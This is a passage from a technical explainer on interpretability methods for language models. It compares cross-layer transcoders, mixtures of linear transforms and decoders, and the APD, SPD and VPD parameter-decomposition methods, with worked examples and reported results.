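The Anthropic team trained these dictionaries on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% with an L0 of 88 for the research model, and 21.7% with an L0 of 235 for Haiku.

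Cross-layer transcoders also replaced every layer of neurons in the research model at once. The modified network's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) has since applied the method to ESM2, a model of protein sequences, and reports recovering 82–89% of its performance.

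Merging layers makes explanations shorter, but it can remove real steps. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into latents in the first layer. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version could not show. If the network does compute the answer through these repeated interactions, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the answer arises.

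The training objective can favour this kind of error. Suppose layer 1 writes A, layer 2 reads A and writes B, and layer 3 reads B and writes C. Three latents, one per layer, could describe these steps. A single latent in layer 1 with decoder vectors for A, B and C reproduces the outputs just as well, with an L0 of 1 instead of 3. But removing B from the residual stream stops the network from writing C, while the single latent still predicts it.

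*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) confirmed, in a toy model that computes Boolean functions through known steps, that cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation. They rewrote deep chains of steps as sums of shallow ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

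### Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder latent always adds the same vector, in varying amounts. This is a poor fit for a layer that transforms its input in a regular way, such as by rotating it. *Circuit Tracing* found that transcoders represent addition with latents that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5. Suppose instead that a network places the digit d at an angle of 36d degrees on a circle. Adding 9 is then a rotation by 324 degrees, which moves 6 (at 216 degrees) to 5 (at 180 degrees). Ten rotations, one for each added digit, cover the 100 ordered pairs of digits that a lookup table would list.

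Kantamneni and Tegmark found circular representations of numbers, as *Circuit Tracing* notes, but some of the latents involved in addition do not fit this description.

In 2025 Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, proposed replacing the fixed vectors with matrices. Their model predicts the layer's output as

$$f(x) = \sum_t \varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t x$$

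The function φ determines which transforms are on and how strongly. Each $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. In the best runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ranks were between 32 and 512, with far more low-rank transforms than high-rank ones.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design, the mixture of decoders. It keeps a dense vector h with as many neuron outputs as the original layer and multiplies it by a weighted sum of matrices $W_n$, only K of which have nonzero weights for a given input. Storing thousands of full matrices would take too many parameters, so each $W_n$ applies a shared matrix D and then rescales the output entries by a short vector $c_n$ specific to that matrix. If $c_n$ contains no zeros, $W_n$ has the same rank as D.

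The table compares the designs for one layer of GPT-2 small, where x and y have 768 entries. It leaves out biases.

| Model | Output for layer ℓ | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| original layer | $\sum_i \mathrm{GELU}(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$ | 3,072 neurons | 4.7 million |
| transcoder | $\sum_i z_i u_i$ | 24,576 latents | 37.7 million |
| cross-layer transcoder | $\sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\sum_i z_i^{\ell'} u_i^{\ell' \to \ell}$ | 24,576 latents per layer | 141.6 million on average |
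| mixture of transforms | $\sum_t \varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t x$ | 279 transforms | 35.6 million |
| mixture of decoders | $\sum_n a_n W_n^T h$ | 21,490 matrices, 3,072 neurons | 37.7 million |

The transcoder and the mixture of decoders have the sizes that Oldfield and colleagues trained. The other two rows are calculations. The cross-layer row assumes the same number of latents in each of the 12 layers, which comes to 1.7 billion weights, compared with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small. The mixture-of-transforms row uses the proportions from Haiku: for every transform of rank 512, there are two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32.

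### The map on each region

A mixture of transforms also divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed set of active transforms. If φ were an on/off switch, the map on each region would be linear, with a matrix equal to the sum of the active $U_t V_t$. With ReLU or JumpReLU, however, an active transform has strength $e_t \cdot x - b_t$, which is affine in x. This strength multiplies $U_t V_t x$, so the transform's output is quadratic in x.

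For example, a single transform in the plane that rotates its input by 90 degrees, with $e = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0.5$, maps (1.5, 1) to (−1, 1.5) and (2.5, 1) to (−2, 5). An affine map would take the midpoint, (2, 1), to the average of these outputs, (−1.5, 3.25), but the transform takes it to (−1.5, 3).

The regions are therefore not polytopes with a single affine map each, although with ReLU or JumpReLU they still have flat sides. Every region's map is still a sum of terms from the same short list, which is not true of the maps in a list of polytopes. The 279 transforms in the table allow more than 10¹⁷ different sets of ten, and someone who understood each transform could work out the map for any set.

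Lindsey and colleagues compared the mixtures with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With equal numbers of parameters and the same L0, the mixtures had much lower reconstruction errors. The smallest mixtures outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, although the researchers note that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results.

They also compared Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives, on the 18-layer model to measure whether each replacement responds to small changes in its input as the original layer does. The mixtures matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and larger transcoders matched it less well than smaller ones.

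Rank gives a likely reason. Like the matrix of an SAE's map, a transcoder's Jacobian has a rank no higher than the number of active latents. For the mixture, the Jacobian is

$$\sum_{t\ \text{on}} \Big( (e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t + (U_t V_t x)\,e_t^T \Big)$$

and its rank can be as high as the sum of the ranks of the active transforms. Ten transforms of rank 64 allow a rank of 640.

The gain in accuracy makes the units harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could describe when a transform is active about as easily as when a transcoder latent is. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. Describing what a transform does to its input was harder. They intend people to study transforms together with SAEs, as links between latents before and after the layer, and they found some links with a clear role. But many links passed through transforms for common words such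 as "is", and others seemed redundant, such as a "France" latent that activated a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform.

Oldfield and colleagues compared mixtures of decoders with transcoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-3B, matching the number of parameters. The networks predicted text better with the mixtures than with transcoders at every sparsity level tested, and the reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The mixtures also did better than skip transcoders, which add an ordinary matrix from input to output. The mixtures were about as good as transcoders on tests of whether single units detect known topics or steer the model's text. The evidence covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters, though Oldfield and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger ones.

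Mixtures of decoders compare less well with transcoders if the aim is to understand the whole layer. Only K matrices are active at a time, but they multiply a dense vector of 3,072 numbers. Those numbers come from neurons with their own nonlinear functions, so the model still contains a dense layer much like the one it replaces. A transcoder may be less accurate, but all of its computation goes through latents that someone could try to interpret.

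### The objection from mismatched functional form

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that all these models share a weakness. The models fit simpler functions to the change from one activation vector to the next, and the form of those functions differs from the network's. This makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights and nonlinear functions that do the computing. According to the paper, researchers therefore cannot easily tell which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or predict what the network will do on a different kind of data.

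A one-dimensional case illustrates the second drawback. Suppose a layer computes max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the data contain only x = 0 and x = 3, the layer's outputs are 0 and 1. A single latent with value max(0, x)/3 reproduces both exactly. But at x = 1.5, the layer returns 1 and the latent gives 0.5. At x = 3, a small increase in x changes the latent's value but not the layer's output. The network's polytopes would reveal the difference, because x = 3 lies in a polytope where the layer is constant.

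*Circuit Tracing* also acknowledges that cross-layer transcoders might not use the network's mechanisms, even if their reconstruction were perfect on the training data.

The usual reply is that an explanation need not have the same form as what it explains, as long as it predicts correctly, including the effects of interventions. Oldfield and colleagues count accurate reconstruction as some evidence that the learned parts together reproduce the layer's computation. *Circuit Tracing* tests the claim more directly by making the same change in the network and in a replacement model built for one prompt. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was about 0.4. The errors grew over later layers, and the replacement model predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately than their directions. These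 results support the reply fairly well for the direction of an effect about one layer away, but poorly for long chains of steps.

The objection applies to some designs more than others. A ReLU transcoder has the same algebraic form as a layer of ReLU neurons, and only the sparsity requirement keeps it from copying the layer neuron by neuron. A cross-layer transcoder differs more from the original network, since its latents write directly to later layers through connections that the network's own neurons lack.

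Someone who wants to know which properties of a prompt led to an answer can accept an approximate description of the layer's computation and check it by intervening. Rewriting the weights requires parts that add up to those weights. Polytopes meet that requirement for ReLU layers, but they describe the computation in terms of neurons, which are hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues try to meet it with parts that are easier to interpret, by splitting the weight matrices.

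## Decomposing a network's parameters

A transcoder is a second model of a layer. Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and writes its weights as a sum of parts, looking for parts of which the network needs only a few on any one input. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, then

$$\theta = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

where each part $P_c$ is a list of the same length. Removing a part means subtracting it from the weights, and what remains is still a network of the same kind. The objection about mismatched functional form therefore does not apply.

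Many ways of splitting a network's weights into a sum of parts are not useful for interpreting it. For example, the weights can be split into one part per neuron, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe this split as perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, with polysemantic parts. They look for parts that add up to the weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, many neurons in several layers may be involved, but they expect a single part to account for it. Removing that part should not change the output on inputs that don't use the fact.

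The three directions at 120 degrees from the first section give a small example. Put them in the columns of a matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a network compresses three features into two numbers and recovers them by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x)$. When only the first feature is present, $W^T W x$ is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU removes the interference, leaving (1, 0, 0). Multiplying the second and third columns of W by any numbers between 0 and 1, in both places where W occurs, shrinks the negative entries, but ReLU still removes them, so the output doesn't change. The natural parts are therefore three matrices that each keep one column of W and set the other two to zero, and an input with one feature needs only one of them. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, cannot find these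 parts because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

Lee Sharkey co-wrote this work and the papers on the two methods that followed it, after co-writing the polytope paper and some of the first papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Dan Braun also worked on both SAEs and parameters. Braun and colleagues start from description length, as Sharkey did when he chose SAEs over polytopes, but they measure the description length of the weights a network uses on each input instead of its activation vectors. They moved away from SAEs partly because of reconstruction errors and evidence that latents are not canonical units.

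### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), published in January 2025, trains parts that are each as large as the whole network. On each batch of inputs it takes these steps:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how strongly each part affects the output.
2. Keep the parts with the largest estimates. The researcher fixes in advance how many to keep on average.
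3. Run the network again with the sum of these parts as its weights, and adjust the parts so that the output matches the original.

Two further losses pull the sum of all the parts towards the real weights and push each part towards low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct parts they knew. For the toy model of superposition, they used five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten. The average cosine similarity between a column of W and the best-matching part was 0.998 in the smaller model and 0.996 in the larger. The parts were too short, at about 89% of the correct length in the smaller model and 94% in the larger, much as SAE latents come out too small under some sparsity penalties.

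In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons was trained to compute 100 functions, each of the form $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. Giving each neuron its own function would cover only half of them, so the trained network spread each function over several neurons. APD found a part for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half the parts but kept those for the active inputs, the output hardly changed. When the removed half included the relevant parts, the errors were large. Some parts also partly handled a second function, and removing them increased the error on inputs that used it. Splitting the 50 neurons between two layers gave similar results, with more of these mixed parts.

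APD was unlikely to work on a language model. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into 38,912 full-sized parts would take about 1.1 trillion numbers. The method also found the correct parts only for a narrow range of settings, including the number of parts to keep, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing a part.

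### Random masks instead of attributions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called parameter subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$$

Subcomponent c reads the activation vector x along $V_c$ and writes a multiple of $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as the three-column example requires. Storing 38,912 of them for the network above takes about 121 million numbers. A mechanism that spans several layers or has a rank above one needs several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

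SPD also drops the gradients and the fixed number of parts. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on the current input, a value g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that one can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that one can remove none of it. To test the predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

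$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and trains the masked network to give the original output. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. A penalty on g pushes every importance down, so a subcomponent should keep a high value only where removing some of it would do harm.

Removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a weaker test than masking them by different amounts. Suppose subcomponent A adds 1 to an output and subcomponent B subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tried this would classify both as unimportant, although the network uses them. Masking A by 0.9 and B by 0.2 changes their combined contribution from 0 to 0.7, which shows that they matter.

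SPD recovered the known parts in all the toy models used to test APD. It also succeeded on two models where APD had failed in practice: a superposition model with an extra identity matrix, and a deeper network with functions spread over layers. A later project applied SPD to a toy transformer that had learned to continue repeated patterns, and to one layer of GPT-2 small. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had checked how the masked network behaves in the worst case.

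The worst case matters because testing with random masks can miss a large error. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, half with each sign, so they sum to zero. Under random masks, the total is typically about 0.09 in magnitude. A mask that keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones gives a total of 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random masks only, they could find masks that made its predictions worse than random guessing.

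### Adversarial parameter decomposition, step by step

Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, goes by VPD because its predecessor had already taken the obvious acronym. It works as follows:

1. Split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, allowing more than the decomposition will probably need.
2. Define a remainder, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^T$, so that the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the matrix. Set the remainder's importance to 0, which means that the network must be able to do without it.
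3. Predict the causal importance of every subcomponent at every position in the text. A single transformer does this, reading the inputs to all the weight matrices at once.
4. Draw random masks between each importance and 1, run the masked network, and measure how far its output probabilities are from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.
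5. Search for the masks in the same range that make the divergence as large as possible, and train the decomposition to reduce the divergence under those masks too.

The search uses gradient ascent on the values r. To save time during training, it carries these values over from one batch to the next and takes three ascent steps on each batch.

The complete training objective has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{adv} + \beta_2 L_{random} + \beta_3 L_{importance} + \beta_4 L_{frequency} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

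The first two are the divergences under adversarial and random masks. $L_{importance}$ penalises high importances, and $L_\Delta$ penalises a large remainder. $L_{frequency}$ deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs, which Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions. If $s_c$ is the total importance of subcomponent c over a batch, this term is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

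Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs and is fully important at 1,000 positions, 500 for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the total importance at 1,000, so $L_{importance}$ does not favor the split. The frequency sum falls from about 9,970 to about 8,970, which gives a reason to split.

The adversarial masks work against the endless splitting that this term might otherwise cause, as sparsity can in SAEs. Suppose a matrix returns a two-number input unchanged, and a decomposition gives each of three directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart, its own subcomponent, $d_i d_i^T$. For the input $d_1$, it marks only the first subcomponent as important, and that subcomponent returns $d_1$. But the three add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the remainder must be −0.5 times the identity. A mask that keeps all three subcomponents and drops the remainder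 returns $1.5\,d_1$. A mask that keeps the remainder and drops the two unimportant subcomponents returns $0.5\,d_1$. Both should return $d_1$, so the decomposition fails, whereas one with two perpendicular subcomponents would pass. The three-latent SAE in the first section can use the same three directions without this problem, because for the input $d_1$ ReLU switches off the other two latents.

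The same requirement also rules out a lookup table with one set of weights for each training input. It should allow explanations of separate inputs to combine, too. If the subcomponents in $S_1$ are enough for input $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ are enough for $x_2$, the network with both sets should still handle both inputs:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2)$$

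A list of polytopes has no such property, though the property is weaker than the compositionality needed in the sunny duck example. It means that the weights for a duck don't disturb the processing of a sunny beach, but a picture of a duck on a sunny day could still need weights that neither case uses.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices of the attention and neuron layers, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embeddings, which contain the rest.

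The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 had nonzero importance at each position. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so this leaves much less to examine.

The table gives the model's prediction loss with different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the unmodified network needed to reach the same loss.

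| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The first two rows show that the remainder contains little that matters. The lower rows show a weaker result, because a network that uses only the subcomponents that supposedly matter performs about as well as one that had received an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, for which the equivalent figure was 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ enormously in size and training efficiency.

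The adversarial test gave worse results. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the strongest masks make the network confidently wrong. The importances therefore don't strictly meet the definition, because some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents strongly affect the output.

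How serious this is depends on how much robustness a decomposition should have. In a network with superposition, unused circuits contribute small amounts of interference that normally cancel, like the 1,000 contributions of 0.01 above, but an unrestricted search can always pick out the ones that add up. The evaluation makes this harder by using the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch, so the search has to find general flaws instead of tuning itself to one text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals people would make in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is needed to combine many local explanations into a global one.

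### Transcoders and the number of units

For comparison, they trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same network and replaced all four layers of neurons at once. VPD gave a lower prediction loss at a given sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per layer output or total active parameters. However, the test favoured VPD because they had trained it to match the network's final output, but the transcoders to match each layer's output.

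Training the transcoders on the final output as well removed VPD's overall advantage. VPD kept a narrower advantage, in that its performance depended less than the transcoders' on the conditions used in training. A replacement for a layer can receive either the original activation vectors or vectors that already contain errors from earlier replacements, and a faithful replacement should do about equally well with both.

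The subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents. In one test, a language model was given several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the odd one. Subcomponents scored about as well as latents from transcoders trained layer by layer, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They scored better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. So VPD does not appear to gain its faithfulness by giving up interpretability.

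The decomposition differed most clearly from the transcoders in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, and neither sparsity nor reconstruction changed much. They counted a subcomponent as alive here if it was active at least once in a million tokens, so the figure differs from the earlier 9,972. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

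This addresses one of Leask and colleagues' complaints about SAEs, that the units depend on the size of the dictionary. It does not make subcomponents canonical, because the researcher still influences their number indirectly through the frequency penalty, which affects how finely VPD divides the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the penalty too low gives fewer subcomponents with more mixed meanings. The results also come from the method's developers and from one small model, although they saw the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

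### Attention, a circuit and an edit

VPD treats attention matrices in the same way as any others, whereas attention has no exact polytopes and transcoders usually hold its patterns fixed. The two vectors whose dot product gives an attention score are called the query (from the position that reads) and the key (from the position it reads). If the matrices that compute them are sums of subcomponents, the score before normalisation splits exactly into one term for each pair:

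$$\text{score}(x, x') = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x)\,(U_c \cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'} \cdot x')$$

One query subcomponent in the second layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Leaving out the rotation that encodes the distance between the query and key positions, it interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one that responds most strongly to "there". The query subcomponent responds to these verbs almost everywhere, but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes earlier, because its response has little effect without a matching key to attend to. Most query and key subcomponents have weights in several attention heads, the units into which the network's designers divided the layer, so a single head is often the wrong unit for studying one of these behaviours.

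To follow a computation through the whole network, Bushnaq and colleagues gave it the words "The princess lost", after which it predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents that this prediction needs, and kept 150. Two pathways contributed most:

- A path through the last attention layer carries information about being female from "princess" to the next position. Removing its final subcomponent makes "his" the most likely next word.
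- A path through the third layer of neurons detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

Pruning without random or adversarial masks left only six subcomponents, which almost exactly matched these two paths. With only those six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when adversarial masks switched some of the other subcomponents partly back on. The six are enough to produce the answer, but they are very far from a complete account of how the network reaches it, since the network also has to suppress other answers. Even with the graph of 150 subcomponents, the probability was only 0.443 under adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues think this weakness affects much of the earlier work that found small circuits by removing everything else.

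The graph for the "prince" prompt had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 in the "princess" graph appeared in it at the same positions. The six-subcomponent version for "prince" also predicted "his" when applied to the "princess" prompt. This suggests that the network defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

In the last demonstration, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the network by hand. Several subcomponents in the third layer are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face. They replaced the writing vector of one with the direction that makes the token "o" more likely, which turns emoticons into surprised faces. They compared this with a small trained update to the same weight matrix. The update did better overall when trained on 947 examples. With only ten, it disturbed nearby text less but did not beat the hand edit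 on text elsewhere. They acknowledge that they picked a task on which the decomposition looked especially clean. The edit still supports their claim that parts made of weights help people find where to intervene, but it does not yet show that editing by hand beats ordinary training when there is enough data.

### Activation patterns as subsets of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a switched-off ReLU neuron, whose weights the network does not use on that input. The comparison with polytopes that follows is an inference from this example and the definitions, not a result they report.

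Take a ReLU layer with input matrix $W_{in}$ and output matrix $W_{out}$, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Both matrices split into one rank-one piece per neuron:

$$W_{in} = \sum_i e_i v_i^T, \qquad W_{out} = \sum_i u_i e_i^T$$

When neuron i is off, neither of its pieces affects the output. An activation pattern is therefore a list of the pieces in use, and together those pieces compute the affine map on the polytope. On each polytope, the pieces of the neurons that are on have importance 1 and the others have importance 0.

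This decomposition meets most of the requirements. The pieces add up exactly to the weights, and each has rank one. An off neuron also stays off if we shrink its pieces in any combination, provided that the bias shrinks along with the input weights. If the bias stays fixed, removing the input weights can switch the neuron on. For example, if $v_i \cdot x$ is −2 and the bias is 1, the neuron computes −1 and is off, but with its input weights removed it computes 1.

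The weakness is that the list is long and its entries are polysemantic. The car-wheel example shows how a different split can do better. Let the columns of this input matrix stand for cat ears, dog noses, car wheels, clock faces and dumbbells, and let the rows be neurons A and B:

$$W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A wheel activates both neurons, so the activation pattern selects both rows of the matrix, which contain weights for all five things. Splitting the matrix by columns gives five rank-one pieces, and only the middle piece is needed for the wheel. APD found pieces of this kind in the toy model of superposition.

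The selections also group inputs differently. If the thresholds are zero, an ear and a clock face each switch on neuron A only, so they share a polytope, but they need different columns. Two inputs can also lie in different polytopes but need the same subcomponents, if they differ only in whether a neuron with no effect on the output is on. An activation pattern shows only which weights go unused because a neuron is off. Weights can also go unused because the activation vector has no component along the direction they read, or because later layers do not use what they write.

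Polytopes have a simpler rule than VPD for deciding which weights are in use, since the sign of each neuron's input gives the activation pattern. VPD uses a transformer to predict causal importances. This transformer has about 540 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, which is roughly eight times as many parameters as the network it helps to explain. It reads the text both before and after a position, while the network under study cannot read the text after it. People learn when a subcomponent matters by reading examples, as they do with SAE latents, rather than from a formula.

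The language model uses GELU neurons, so its on/off patterns are only approximate. VPD doesn't need a sharp boundary between on and off, because it evaluates a subcomponent by how removing it affects the network's output.

### How subcomponents still interact

Splitting the weights does not remove the nonlinear function between them. If subcomponent c of the input matrix has the strength $a_c = V_c \cdot x$, neuron i computes

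$$\mathrm{GELU}\Big(\sum_c U_{ic}\,a_c + b_i\Big)$$

and, as with interference between features, the contributions add up inside the function but not outside it. How much this matters depends on the bias. At zero bias, two subcomponents that each contribute 1 give 0.84 alone but 1.95 together. With a bias of 3, each raises the output by almost exactly 1, alone or together, because the neuron is already far above its threshold.

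For ReLU neurons the separation would be exact. As long as the activation vector stays in one polytope, the layer's output is an affine function of the strengths $a_c$, so the subcomponents' effects add. They interact only when one of them moves a neuron across its threshold. The network's polytopes would therefore still determine where the subcomponents can be treated independently, even though the subcomponents are better units than the neurons. This, too, follows from the formula for a ReLU layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not test it.

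Their graphs do not capture these interactions. An edge from one subcomponent to another is the gradient of the second's strength with respect to the first's, multiplied by the first's strength and its causal importance. This local estimate has the same weakness as attribution graphs between SAE latents. It can also understate the effect of removing a subcomponent when an attention weight is so close to 1 that small changes hardly move it. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say they have built only attribution graphs, which show how strongly one part influenced another on one input. They distinguish these from a computational graph, which someone could use to calculate the output without the original network.

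A preliminary study by Bushnaq and colleagues of how subcomponents interact at the neurons suggests that the interactions may be simpler than the worst case. They speculate that the training objective favours this, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact. This is plausible, because if removing one subcomponent changed the effect of another that mattered, the first would have to count as important too, and the penalty discourages that. The last layer uses the most subcomponents, with an average of 92 important at each position, spread over six matrices. That gives at most about 4,200 pairs, which is too many for a person to work through by hand at every position. Bushnaq and colleagues leave a full description of the interactions to future work.
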